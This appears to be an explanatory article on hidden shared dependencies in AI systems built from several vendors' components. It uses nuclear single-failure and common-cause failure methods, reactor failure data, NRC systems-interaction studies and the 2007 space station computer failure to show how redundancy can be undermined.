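# Hidden Shared Dependencies in AI Systems Built from Several Vendors' Components

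## Redundancy, independence and the single-failure test

A hidden shared dependency is something that two supposedly independent components both need, but that is missing from the documents people used to judge their independence. It may be a power supply, a data centre, a login service, a contractor or a model. Engineers of reactors and aircraft have worried about such dependencies for decades. They now matter in AI too, because a company that builds a product on large language models often runs only a small part of the system itself. It rents a model from one vendor, arranges a second vendor as a backup, buys a filter for harmful content from someone else and puts its own software on rented computers. Even if each vendor describes its own part accurately, there may be no record of what the parts have in common.

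Redundancy means having more than one component able to perform the same function, so that one can fail without loss of the function. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it more strictly in its nuclear safety glossary, requiring that each component be able to perform the function "regardless of the state of operation or failure of any other". Two pumps that both stop when one circuit breaker trips do not meet that condition.

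A layered system instead puts several different safeguards between a fault and harm. In a chat service that answers medical questions, the model's training may lead it to refuse dangerous requests, a filter may check the question and the answer, and staff may watch the logs. None of these can fully replace another, but each may catch something the others missed, provided they tend to miss different things. Koopman (2014) makes the same point about software in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, arguing that one task should not both perform an action and monitor it for faults, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too. Redundancy and layering therefore both rely on independence, and the next section calculates how much protection a shared dependency removes.

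### The parts of an AI deployment

Most multi-vendor deployments include the parts below. Who runs each part varies by customer, which is one reason the dependencies are hard to see.

| Part | What it does | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the main model and answers requests over the internet | An AI company, on its own or rented computers |
| Fallback provider | Answers requests when the main provider cannot | A second AI company, or a cloud company that resells models |
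| Gateway | Receives the application's requests and routes them to one of several model providers | The customer, or a vendor that hosts it |
| Safety filter | Checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones | The model provider, the customer or a specialist vendor |
| Monitoring | Records errors, delays and usage, and alerts staff | The customer, often through a vendor's service |
| Identity service | Confirms who or what is making a request, and issues credentials | The customer's IT department, often through a vendor |
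| Cloud region | Groups data centres in one area into a single location for customers | A cloud company |
| Data centre | Houses the computers and supplies power, cooling and network connections | A cloud company, or a landlord that leases space to one |

The gateway is the newest of these. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) traces the current products, such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, to 2023 and 2024, when developers wanted one interface to a growing number of model providers. A gateway spreads load between providers, switches to another when one fails, and enforces limits on cost and request rates. Because every request passes through it, a customer who installs a gateway to survive the loss of a provider has added a component whose own failure stops everything, unless a second copy is running elsewhere.

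A model provider, often drawn as a single box on a customer's diagram, is itself made up of many components. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters and run across clusters of specialised chips, at a scale where hardware faults are routine. It also criticises earlier research surveys for staying inside one layer, such as chips, scheduling or safety guardrails, and seldom connecting it to the others. A customer who files a separate vendor document for each component is likely to have a similar gap, since no single document covers the connections.

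How a safeguard fails matters as much as whether it fails. It fails open if requests go through unchecked while it is unavailable, and fails closed if they are blocked.

### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

If the main provider and the fallback provider both stop responding within the same hour, the customer sees a single outage, but it could have any of three quite different causes.

The first is a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail because of one shared cause. For example, both providers might run in the same cloud region, which then loses its network connection. The IAEA's examples of causes include design and manufacturing faults, maintenance errors and natural events. The components need not fail in the same way, so one provider might return errors while the other becomes too slow to use. When they do fail in the same way, the IAEA uses the narrower term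 "common mode failure". Other engineers, including Koopman, use "common mode" for any failure from a shared cause, and older documents may do the same.

In a cascade, one component's failure makes another fail, for example by sending it extra load. When the main provider stops, a gateway may send all the traffic to a fallback that can handle only a fraction of it, and the fallback then rejects most requests. Pandey and Singh observed a small cascade while stress-testing a gateway. Their provider returned a brief error, and all 100 of their test agents waited the same fixed interval before trying again. The agents then retried together, used up the provider's rate limit, and repeated the cycle. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. That figure comes from one test campaign with one retry setting, so it can't be generalized to other systems. The mechanism is general, however, and has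 long been known in distributed computing as a "thundering herd". The usual remedy is to add a random variation to each client's waiting time.

The remaining possibility is that two unrelated failures overlap by coincidence. For example, a hardware fault might stop the main provider while a bad software update stops the fallback.

In a cascade, the fallback would have kept working if the main provider had not failed. In a common-cause failure or a coincidence, it would have failed anyway, and only the discovery of a shared element distinguishes the two. Without a record that both providers used the same region, an investigator may well file the event as a coincidence and expect it not to recur.

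The IAEA's terms overlap, since its list of possible common causes includes "an unintended cascading effect". Keeping them apart is still useful because each type of failure needs a different fix. Moving one provider to another region removes the common cause but doesn't prevent overload. Spare capacity and better retry settings help with overload but not with a regional outage. The options for coincidental failures are quicker repair or a third provider.

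When two components seem to fail at the same time, one may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. The IAEA counts a component as failed as soon as it becomes unable to function, whether or not it is needed then, and a failure in a backup may stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. If a fallback provider's credentials expire in March and the customer finds out in June, the fallback failed in March. Koopman gives the example of a twin-engine aircraft, whose crew must learn immediately that one engine has failed so that they can land before the other fails.

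AI systems can also fail silently, reporting success and passing their health checks while damaging the content. Pandey and Singh worry most about these failures. In one case, two processes handled the same conversation at the same time, and the second overwrote what the first had saved. Parts of the conversation vanished, but every request still returned a success code, and the testers noticed only because they happened to be measuring how consistent the model's answers stayed over a long exchange. Pandey and Singh's catalogue has just five entries, three of them from a single product's bug tracker, so it cannot show how common silent failures are, but it does show that passing a health check is weak evidence that a backup works.

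### The single-failure criterion

Nuclear regulators turned these concerns into a pass-or-fail test called the single-failure criterion. As the IAEA defines it, a system must still be able to perform its safety function despite any single failure. For example, a pump may fail as long as the system can still cool the reactor core after an accident. Designers usually meet the criterion by providing two or more independent sets of equipment for the same function.

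What the single-failure criterion requires depends on what counts as one failure. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a consultants' report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, quote the definition in US federal regulations: "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." The IAEA likewise includes any failures that follow from the first. Read literally, these definitions count a common-cause failure or a cascade as one failure, however many components it disables, so the system must still perform its function after either. The criterion does not require a system to survive two independent failures that happen to coincide. Similarly, the IAEA's "double contingency principle" for plants that process nuclear fuel holds that an uncontrolled chain reaction should be impossible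 unless at least two unlikely and independent changes happen together.

The versions that Basic and Vrbanic compare also differ in ways that matter for anyone who wants to borrow the test:

- The IAEA's design requirements treat spurious action as a kind of failure, meaning that equipment acts when it should not. A safety filter that suddenly blocks every harmless request would be an AI equivalent.
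- European electricity companies, in their joint requirements for new reactors, include failures that already exist unnoticed when the emergency begins. They exclude single errors by operators.
- Some countries require the function to survive one failure while other equipment is out of service for maintenance or testing, which in effect means two spares.
- Designers may sometimes leave out passive components, such as pipes, if they can justify it by the quality of the part.

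The last point has never been fully settled in the United States. The federal regulations, in a copy that CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026, still list single failures of passive components in fluid systems among the matters that need further work. In an AI deployment, a settings file or a security certificate might be exempted in the same way, because it is passive and seems too simple to fail.

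Regulators saw a harder problem with the single-failure criterion early on. *Item C-13*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1978 list of open safety problems, first concerned identical components that fail together in identical conditions. It later grew to cover the use of the same sensors for both control and protection, "domino effect" sequences, and simultaneous failures from one fault. According to the NRC, the criterion cannot be used to predict the consequences or probabilities of any of these.

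This is probably consistent with the federal definition, which counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure. The definition covers how to count a shared failure once an analyst knows about it, but provides no method for finding one. During the 1980s the NRC wrote separate rules for some multiple failures. A 1984 rule covers failure of a reactor's normal shutdown system when it is needed. It requires pressurised water reactors to have other equipment to start emergency cooling water and stop the turbine, and that equipment must be independent of the shutdown system from the sensor's output to the final device. A 1988 rule requires plants to withstand, for a specified time, losing both the outside grid and their own emergency generators at once. In both cases the regulator named the combined failure itself rather than waiting for a review of individual components to reveal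 it.

### How every component can pass and the system still fail

A single point of failure is an element whose loss alone stops a function from working. Koopman's simplest example is an aircraft whose two engines draw on the same fuel pump. The aircraft will still fly if either engine fails, so checking the engines one at a time reveals no problem, even though a pump failure can stop both.

Koopman also describes a less obvious case, from a 1999 study of electronic throttle control at Siemens Automotive. The design had two electrical signals for the throttle, so that the loss of one would leave the other. But both signals went through a single converter in the processor, which the study identified as a critical flaw. A reviewer could miss this flaw by checking only for a spare signal, which the design had.

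The same thing can happen in an AI deployment without any vendor making a mistake. Suppose a hospital has an assistant that helps staff sort incoming messages by urgency. The assistant has two model providers, two copies of the gateway and two copies of a safety filter. When each of the six components is checked separately, its counterpart takes over if it fails.

In the system the hospital actually runs, however, both gateways get their credentials from one identity service. If that service fails, no request gets through once the current credentials expire, even though both gateways are running and both providers are healthy. The identity service wasn't listed as part of the redundant design, so nobody asked what its substitute was.

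Now suppose that both filters load their rules from storage in the cloud region where the first provider runs, and that they cannot work without it. If the region fails, the hospital loses its first provider and both filters at the same time. The second provider takes over as planned. If the filters fail closed, the assistant stops even though a working model is available. If they fail open, staff receive unfiltered answers from the second provider, and a reviewer who measured only whether requests got an answer would record the switch as a success. A test of the assembled system therefore has to check whether the safeguards still work as well as whether requests get answers.

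The European requirements that Basic and Vrbanic describe apply the single-failure criterion to an "assembly of equipment", meaning the whole combination of systems and components that performs a specific function. Testing the assembly has a wider scope than checking components. The list of things to remove also has to come from what is running, including connections and supporting services that nobody bought as safety equipment, whereas a component check takes its list from a design diagram or a purchase list.

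A system's configuration is the set of components, connections, settings and suppliers in use at a given time, as opposed to the intended design. Nuclear operators keep track of theirs through configuration management, which the IAEA defines as documenting a facility's characteristics, including its computer systems and software, and making sure that people assess, approve and record every change. Customers of AI vendors can do this for their own settings but often not for a vendor's, and a vendor may move a service to a different region without telling them.

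A configuration-level single-failure review combines the two ideas. Reviewers remove each element of the deployed configuration in turn, on paper or in a test, and check which functions and safeguards remain. The term describes a practice assembled from older engineering methods and is not the name of a published standard. The published standards closest to it concern nuclear plants. IEEE Standard 379 (IEEE, 2014) covers how to apply the single-failure criterion to electrical power, instruments and controls, and includes examples of undetectable failures. *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* does the same for pipes, pumps and valves, while *EN 62340:2010* (2010) deals with common-cause failures in instruments and controls. An AI customer borrowing from these standards must still decide what counts as an element, including whether an expired credential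 or a supplier's supplier does. A vendor's claim to have passed such a review therefore means little without a list of the elements removed.

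## The arithmetic of a shared dependency

If two units fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is the product of their separate chances of being down. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, in the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, defines a dependent failure as a set of failures for which this multiplication gives the wrong answer. When the units share an element, the product underestimates the chance that both are down.

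### Two providers and one identity service

Suppose a customer uses two model providers, either of which can handle the full load alone. Each is unavailable for a fraction p of the time for reasons specific to it. Both also depend on the same identity service, which is unavailable for a fraction s of the time.

The customer can lose the function in two ways. The identity service may be down, which has probability s. Or it may be working, with probability 1 − s, while both providers are down for their own reasons, which has probability p². The two cases cannot overlap, so the total unavailability is their sum:

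s + (1 − s)p²

With p = 0.01 and s = 0.001, this comes to about 0.0011, or 9.6 hours a year. A customer who overlooked the identity service would calculate 0.0001, or 0.9 hours. The identity service is ten times as reliable as either provider, but it causes about nine-tenths of the downtime.

Adding a third provider barely helps. The unavailable fraction becomes s + (1 − s)p³, which is about 0.001, or 8.8 hours a year. If all three providers were independent, downtime would be about 32 seconds a year. Halving the downtime of both original providers also helps little, leaving a total of about 9.0 hours. Halving the identity service's downtime reduces the total to 5.3 hours.

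As a rule of thumb, a shared element matters once s is comparable to p². In this example p² is 0.0001, or 53 minutes a year, so even a shared service with 99.99% availability roughly doubles the pair's downtime. Shared elements also add up. If all requests pass through a single gateway that is down for another 0.001 of the time, the total downtime rises to about 18 hours a year.

Separate records for each provider won't reveal the problem. Each log would accurately show an unavailability of about 0.011, counting both the provider's own outages and those of the identity service. Squaring 0.011 to estimate how long both providers are down at once gives 1.1 hours a year, about a ninth of the true figure. The customer has to compare the times of the outages to see that some coincide.

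The formula also applies to two safety filters that fail open. Here p is the chance that a working filter misses a harmful request, and s is the chance that a shared fault has disabled both filters. The formula still assumes that working filters miss requests independently, which is wrong if they make the same mistakes on hard inputs.

### The beta factor

The calculation above requires knowing what the shared element is and how often it fails. For causes that nobody has identified, engineers have used a cruder model since the 1970s. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If each unit has a total failure probability Q, then βQ of it is shared and (1 − β)Q is the unit's own. A pair fails with probability of about

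βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, which is nearly eleven times the figure for independent units. Even β = 0.01 roughly doubles the independent figure.

This is the same calculation as before, but without specifying the shared cause. In the earlier example, the identity service accounted for about 9% of each provider's downtime, and putting β = 0.09 and Q = 0.011 into the beta formula gives the same 0.0011. Beta is usually calculated from the number of failures rather than hours of downtime, so it will understate the shared downtime if shared outages last longer than ordinary ones.

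The beta model also shows why adding more copies stops helping. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture slides on data-centre availability, gives the example of ten units that each fail with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. With a beta of just 0.01, it is about 10⁻⁴.

### Known causes, unknown causes and double counting

An analyst who knows about a shared element should normally model it by name, with its own failure probability. The model then shows what would happen if the customer duplicated or removed that element, which a beta factor cannot do. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for reactors in which one digital system controls several pieces of equipment, while keeping the statistical factors for redundant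 parts that fail together from the same cause.

Beta is better suited to causes that are hard to list in advance. *Common Cause Failures* rates the loss of a supporting system, such as electrical power, as easy to anticipate, and a design or material flaw common to all the units as very hard to anticipate. In an AI deployment, the reliability model should include the identity service by name, but it can account for an undiscovered bug in software that both providers use only through beta.

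Using both methods can count one cause twice. Suppose the customer estimates β = 0.1 from a log that includes the identity service's outages, then adds the identity service to the model with s = 0.001. The predicted downtime roughly doubles, from 9.5 to 18 hours a year, though the system has not changed. Removing the known events from the data before estimating β avoids this. If a provider failed 100 times, ten of those failures also stopped the other provider, and the identity service caused eight of the ten, then the remaining β is 2 out of 92, or about 0.02.

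Professional analysts make a similar mistake. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, some reactor models include the same diesel generators in several overlapping groups, each with its own common-cause term, which may overestimate the risk.

### Groups of three or more

For three units, the beta model assumes that any shared failure disables all of them, but in practice a shared cause may disable only two. The multiple Greek letter model allows for this by adding more fractions, with further letters for larger groups. In this model, beta is the chance that a unit's failure has a cause that also disables at least one other unit, and gamma is the chance that such a cause disables a third as well.

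The alpha factor model counts events instead. Each factor αₖ is the share of all failure events in the group that disable exactly k units. If one working unit out of three is enough, the NRC gives the probability of losing all three as

(α₁Q)³ + 1.5(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers a shared failure of two units plus a separate failure of the third, and the last covers a shared failure of all three. This version assumes that operators test the units at staggered times.

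With real values, the choice of model makes a large difference. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates α₂ at about 0.0055 and α₃ at about 0.0051 for electrically driven pumps that fail to start in US reactors. With Q = 0.01, three such pumps would all be unavailable for about 27 minutes a year. The beta model, which treats every shared failure as total, gives about 56 minutes, which is too high by a factor of two. Assuming independence gives 32 seconds, which is too low by a factor of about fifty.

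Another model, the binomial failure rate model, assumes that shocks hit the whole group and that each unit then fails with a fixed probability. Kelly and Hemphill compared several methods on simulated data as sparse as that from real plants. The binomial model did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but it could underestimate them when the failures did not follow its assumptions.

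Most reactor operators have replaced beta with the multiple Greek letter model, but the NRC still considers beta useful when data are limited or a simple approach is enough. A customer with two AI vendors and a short incident log is in that position. The two models are also identical for a group of two.

### What reactor records show

The best public measurements come from US nuclear plants. Ma and Kvarfordt used equipment failure reports from 2006 to 2020. The factors below are for groups of two, where α₂ equals beta, and each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

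| Component and failure | Common-cause events | Independent failures (rounded) | Factor for a pair | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generator fails to start | 1 | 153 | 0.0083 | 0.0009–0.022 |
| Emergency diesel generator fails to keep running | 3 | 182 | 0.014 | 0.002–0.033 |
| Electrically driven pump fails to start | 4 | 340 | 0.011 | 0.002–0.026 |
| Containment vacuum breaker (a type of valve) fails to open | 0 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.00005–0.063 |

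Most of these estimates rest on very few shared failures. The valve in the last row has no shared failures on record, yet its factor is about twice that of a diesel generator failing to start. The statistical method starts from an average over all components, about 0.02, and adjusts it using each component's own record. The valve's six failures are too few to move the estimate far, so its factor of 0.016 mostly reflects a lack of data.

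The highest factor Ma and Kvarfordt report is 0.153, for the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, when extreme environmental conditions clog them. All the screens draw on the same body of water, so a mass of drifting sea grass can block several at once. For an imaginary pair of units with Q = 0.01, the screens' factor would mean about 14 hours of downtime a year, compared with 1.6 hours using the factor for diesel generators failing to start. The β = 0.1 in the worked example is therefore high by reactor standards, though lower than the screens' factor.

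The average estimate for a pair fell from about 0.04 on data from 1991–2005 to about 0.02 on data from 1997–2015. The number of common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. Fewer events are good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues warn that there may soon be too few to produce meaningful estimates without a new method.

### Whether the values transfer to AI vendors

These factors describe near-identical machines, often side by side and maintained by the same staff. Two AI companies with different models and different engineers ought to share fewer causes of failure.

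The reactor data partly support this. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, it tells analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 when they model failures across units. The 10% figure is uncertain because the database records events one unit at a time, so reviewers have to infer the connections between units. It still suggests that separation makes shared failures considerably less likely, even between machines of the same type.

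However, buying from different suppliers does not guarantee separation. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals the pumps failed on both electrically driven and steam-driven pumps, which had similar parts. The NRC also cautions that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design.

Software could instead raise beta. Two copies of a program with the same bug will often fail on the same input, so beta could be close to 1 for that kind of failure. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang note in *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (2020) that most redundant digital designs in reactors use similar platforms or software. They also report that data on software failures are scarce and that analysts have no agreed method for estimating software reliability.

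When Ma and Kvarfordt count common-cause events in reactors, they exclude failures caused by equipment outside the component's own boundary, because reactor analysts model those dependencies separately. An identity service or a cloud region is outside an AI provider's boundary in the same sense, so a customer who uses a reactor beta of 0.01 to allow for hidden shared dependencies is using a number that excludes most of the failures they cause. The objection is therefore right that reactor values don't transfer, but it doesn't follow that the true value for AI vendors is lower.

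### Cloud models and a customer's own data

Some models of cloud services represent the shared parts explicitly instead of relying on one factor. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (Bibartiu, Dürr and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of components in which each one's chance of failing depends on the state of those it needs. In one example, a computer fails if its rack fails or if both of its power supplies fail. A second diagram covers the network connections, and the software combines the two to calculate how often the whole service is available.

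Redundant copies can each answer a request alone, whereas replicated copies must first agree with one another. For example, a database with seven replicas in two data centres works only while at least four of them, a majority, can communicate. However the owner divides the replicas, one site has at least four. Losing that site leaves at most three, so the database stops. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the seven replicas does not account for this dependency on a single site.

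The engineer has to supply the failure probabilities and the connections, so the method can't find a dependency that nobody has entered. Bibartiu and colleagues suggest that engineers who know little about their network represent it as a single switch with one overall failure probability. That switch works much like a beta factor, and someone still has to choose its failure probability.

A customer could try to estimate beta from its own incidents, but most won't have enough data. Suppose one provider has failed 20 times and the other stayed up every time. If the failures are independent trials, beta could still be as high as about 0.14 at 95% confidence. Ruling out a beta above 0.01 would take about 300 failures with none shared. Until then, it makes more sense to repeat the calculation with several values, perhaps from 0.01 to 0.15, and check whether the decision to pay for a second provider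 changes.

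## How separate teams create dependencies that nobody records

An analyst can include a shared element in a reliability model only after somebody has noticed it. In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem of dependencies that designers had missed. Its *Item A-17* reports that a number of significant events before then had involved dependencies that nobody intended or recognised, some of them between redundant safety systems that people believed to be independent. The NRC closed the issue in 1989 with no new requirements, having judged that further broad searches would not be cost-effective.

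### Designers and reviewers divided the plant in the same way

The programme began with a worry about how engineers divided up their work. The NRC's *Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants* (1980), the plan for the study, explains that separate groups of civil, electrical, mechanical, structural, chemical, hydraulic and nuclear engineers worked on each plant, alongside geologists, seismologists and meteorologists. The NRC staff who then checked the design were divided in a similar way. The NRC's review manual assigned each topic to a unit responsible for one plant system, such as the containment, or one discipline, such as materials engineering. Other units had secondary responsibility where topics overlapped.

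Two groups of designers could therefore both miss a dependency between, for example, the ventilation and the electrical supply, and two groups of reviewers could then miss it too. The NRC wanted to know whether such effects could undermine "the presumed redundancy and independence of safety systems".

Designers already carried out some reviews across disciplines, and the NRC staff expected the study to confirm that existing rules controlled the risk acceptably. But according to the plan, the subject cut across every discipline, group and division at the agency, so a proper review might need a new unit.

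In April 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created the Systems Interaction Branch. A year later, in a draft titled *The Systems Interaction Branch Approach to Systems Interactions in LWR's* (1981), the branch described its job as searching for "hidden dependencies" and providing an overview of the plant that seemed to be missing. (LWRs are light water reactors, the standard American type.) The branch planned to start with non-safety equipment, where it expected more trouble because earlier reviews had concentrated on removing single failures from the safety systems.

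Murphy, Casada and colleagues (1985), in *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources*, trace the issue to 1974, when a committee advising the regulator first asked for a study. They list four reasons experts doubted that plant reviews were complete: reviewers often took one system at a time, the systems were complicated, designers did not always consider everything a system needed to operate, and specialists found it hard to keep communicating well with one another.

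### What counts as a systems interaction

The NRC's *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17, "Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants"* (1989), the letter that closed the issue, defines a systems interaction as one credible failure in one system, component or structure whose effects spread to others through "inconspicuous or unanticipated interdependencies". The other parts need not break, so a healthy pump that stops because it received a false signal also counts.

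The NRC says that a systems interaction differs from an ordinary single failure mainly because something about the failure, or how it spreads, is not obvious. The definition therefore depends partly on what people knew. If two plants had the same pipe connecting the same two systems, but only one plant's engineers had analysed it, the pipe would be an ordinary dependency in that plant and a systems interaction in the other.

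An interaction is "adverse" if it has at least one of five results:

- It weakens redundant parts of a safety system that the plant's safety analysis treats as independent. The NRC notes that this would violate the single-failure criterion.
- Equipment outside the safety systems weakens a safety system, which means that the supposed isolation between them does not work.
- It starts an accident and also weakens the equipment or the displays needed to deal with it.
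- It does the same with a milder disturbance, such as an automatic shutdown of the reactor.
- It requires operators to work outside the control room and blocks their way, for example by closing fire doors.

The programme also sorted interactions by how they spread. In functional coupling, systems share a component or have an electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical connection. In 1980, a tube failed in a cooler attached to an air compressor at Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland. According to Murphy and colleagues, compressed air leaked into one half of the plant's service water system, which supplies cooling water, then reached the redundant half through a shared pipe and stopped all service water flow.

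Systems are spatially coupled when they share a location or when ventilation or drains connect their locations. At the Calvert Cliffs 2 reactor in 1983, water from a toilet dripped onto a control-rod cabinet and short-circuited equipment inside, and a control rod dropped. An engineer drawing the control circuits would have had no reason to include the plumbing.

In coupling through induced operator action, a fault in the plant misleads operators into doing the wrong thing or stops them from doing the right one. The NRC excludes random mistakes and sabotage from this category. In an AI deployment, if a monitoring page still shows old data, staff might send traffic to a provider that has already failed.

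Different kinds of coupling require different search methods. The NRC branch thought that inspectors could find spatial couplings by walking through a plant, but that they could not readily find functional or human ones that way.

### The Oak Ridge survey of operating events

The NRC commissioned the survey by Murphy and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to find out what kinds of interaction had occurred. They screened over 4,000 events, mostly from reports that power plants had sent to the regulator before 1984. They used keywords to search for failures of redundant equipment, accidents, fires, floods and similar events. They reviewed about 400 in detail and found that 204 met the definition of an adverse interaction. A second search, based on what the 204 had in common, produced another 500 events, of which 31 met the definition.

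Murphy and colleagues sorted the resulting 235 events into 23 categories, including these:

| Category | Events | How the failure spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or offsite power and emergency power | 34 | A fault or a badly timed switch in one supply overloads, disconnects or damages the other |
| Common support systems or cross-connections | 18 | Two systems, or two redundant halves of one, rely on the same supporting service |
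| Vapour or gas in safety systems | 15 | Air, steam or another gas gets into pumps that should contain only water |
| Fire protection | 10 | Sprinklers wet electrical equipment or let water into oil and fuel |
| Plant drains | 8 | Drains that are too small, or that lack valves, let water reach safety equipment |
| Instrument power failures | 5 | Safety systems lose the power for their instruments |

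Another 51 events, more than a fifth of the total, went into two catch-all categories for "other" functional and spatial dependencies.

Only 95 of the 235 events had actually happened. In the other 140, the dependency existed but no failure had yet triggered it. Functional coupling accounted for 135 events, spatial coupling for 96 and induced operator action for four. The last figure may be misleading, because operators are most likely to make such errors during severe accidents, and the databases contained very little data from those. Murphy and colleagues note that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved an interaction of this kind.

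People discovered 79 of the 95 actual events because something went wrong during operation, and only 12 through testing or maintenance. Vendor notices and design checks revealed 97 of the 140 potential events. Reviews on paper could therefore find hidden dependencies before they caused trouble, although the survey can't show how many they missed.

These counts are not rates, because they aren't divided by a measure such as years of operation, and Murphy and colleagues deliberately searched where they expected to find interactions. They also counted a design flaw once for each plant that had it. When Westinghouse warned that a faulty level reading in one tank could destroy a set of pumps, five plants reported the problem, and the researchers counted it as five events.

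Plants also filed more reports over time, from 238 in 1969 to 5,657 in 1983. The number of interactions per year peaked in 1980, which Murphy and colleagues attribute mainly to the extra design reviews after Three Mile Island. They did not assess how dangerous each category was. The counts of 34 power events and 5 instrument power events therefore don't show that power events are seven times as common, or that they matter more.

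### When one power failure starts the incident and disables the response

In seven of the 34 power events, circuit breakers could not operate because the failure had also cut the power that moves them. The worst was at Zion 2 in Illinois in September 1976, when the plant lost direct-current power. The turbine shut down, but the main generator's breaker could not open. The pumps that supply the steam generators with water normally stop when that breaker opens, so they kept running and supplied far too much. The loss of power that upset the reactor also kept other breakers from disconnecting equipment from an emergency diesel generator, which overloaded and caught fire.

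The NRC describes a more general way this can happen. Plants often run ordinary equipment from the same supply as safety equipment, with an isolation device that protects the supply from faults in the ordinary equipment. The device doesn't help if the supply itself fails. The ordinary equipment then stops, which may disturb the reactor, and the safety equipment on that supply is unavailable at the same time. If the failed supply powers instruments and controls, operators may also lose some of the displays they would use to work out what had happened.

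When two failures share a cause, multiplying their probabilities can badly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose a disturbance occurs once a year, and the display that operators need for it is out of order 0.1% of the time. If the two are independent, operators will face the disturbance without the display about once in a thousand years. If a power supply that fails once in twenty years causes both, they will face it at least once in twenty years, which is fifty times as often.

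The NRC singled out the power supplies for instruments and controls as vulnerable to relatively significant interactions, and referred the problem to a wider programme on electrical reliability. It added that most of the events had affected only one of a plant's redundant electrical divisions, so they fell strictly outside the A-17 definition, and that plants had already improved their operators' ability to cope. The NRC was also concerned about other supporting systems, including cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. Operating records contained relatively few notable failures of these systems, but risk assessments had consistently shown that they could be important. The NRC thought designers and reviewers might have given them less attention than the main safety systems.

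A customer of AI vendors can easily create the same problem. If its staff sign in to their monitoring tool through the same identity service that supplies the gateways' credentials, an outage of that service will stop the application and lock staff out of the tool they need to find the cause.

### The space station's computers, June 2007

The computers that controlled the International Space Station's thrusters and life support from its Russian segment failed together in June 2007, while a visiting space shuttle crew was installing new solar arrays. There were two computer systems, each with three identical units that Burmeister and Hartmann (2019), in *Data Management System of the Russian Computer*, call "fault containment regions". The design was meant to keep a fault in one unit from spreading to the others. On 13 June all the units lost power. SpaceNews reported in July that the station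 then had to rely on its American segment and the shuttle's thrusters to control its orientation.

Several organisations had built the parts involved. The European Space Agency (ESA) had supplied the computers to Russia in exchange for docking equipment, according to *International Space Station* (2007), a statement it issued during the crisis. A European consortium led by Astrium in Bremen, with Belgian, Dutch and French partners, developed the computers, according to ESA's *European brains behind Russian Space Station module*. The Russian company RSC Energia wrote the application software, according to ESA's *DMS-R*. The Russian and American segments also shared a power grid, to which the shuttle crew had just connected the new solar arrays.

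Because the failure coincided with that work, investigators first suspected the new power source. Russian officials blamed "dirty" power from NASA's arrays, and ESA thought an external event that the computers' designers had not allowed for might have caused the crash. *Computers shut down again for more troubleshooting* (Harwood, 2007) reported on 15 June that the computers still failed to start properly after the crew cut them off from the American arrays. The crew then used jumper cables to bypass a protection circuit, and four of the six units restarted.

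James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, later obtained NASA's internal reports and described the cause in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). A power-monitoring device sat between the power supply and the computers. If it detected a surge too large for the ordinary filters, it sent a "power off" command to protect the computers, and one command path led to all three redundant units. Cosmonauts who took the equipment apart found water and corrosion on the device's connector pins. The corrosion had short-circuited a command line, and the resulting false command turned off all three units.

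The water probably came from a faulty dehumidifier nearby, which was meant to protect the computers. It released bursts of vapour as it switched on and off, and cold air from it helped to chill the cables until the vapour condensed. In the A-17 programme's terms, the dehumidifier was spatially coupled to the cables, and the command path functionally coupled the three units, so the dehumidifier was a single point of failure for the computers.

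Oberg blames Russian engineers for designing the circuit, but he does not name the maker of the monitoring device. He relies on NASA's documents and sharply criticizes its Russian partners, so his view of who was at fault deserves some caution. The physical evidence has other support. A NASA manager had already told reporters in July about corrosion in an electronics box and odd readings in its cables.

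Whoever designed the command path obviously knew it existed but, according to Oberg, had not foreseen that a fault in it could turn off every unit. Neither Oberg nor ESA, in its statement, says whether the engineers in Bremen knew that their three units shared this path.

### How the record comes to be incomplete

Unrecorded dependencies usually start when responsibility is split between teams. Each team gets a part to build and a way to test it, and can do both well without knowing much about the other parts. During the space station crisis, Astrium tested spare computers in Bremen. Those spares presumably had no corroded connector attached, so even thorough tests were unlikely to reproduce the fault.

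Teams whose parts connect usually agree on an interface document that lists what passes between those parts. For a gateway and a safety filter, it might specify the request format, a time limit and the error codes. Services that each part gets from elsewhere, such as power, cooling or credentials, are easy to leave out because neither team provides them to the other.

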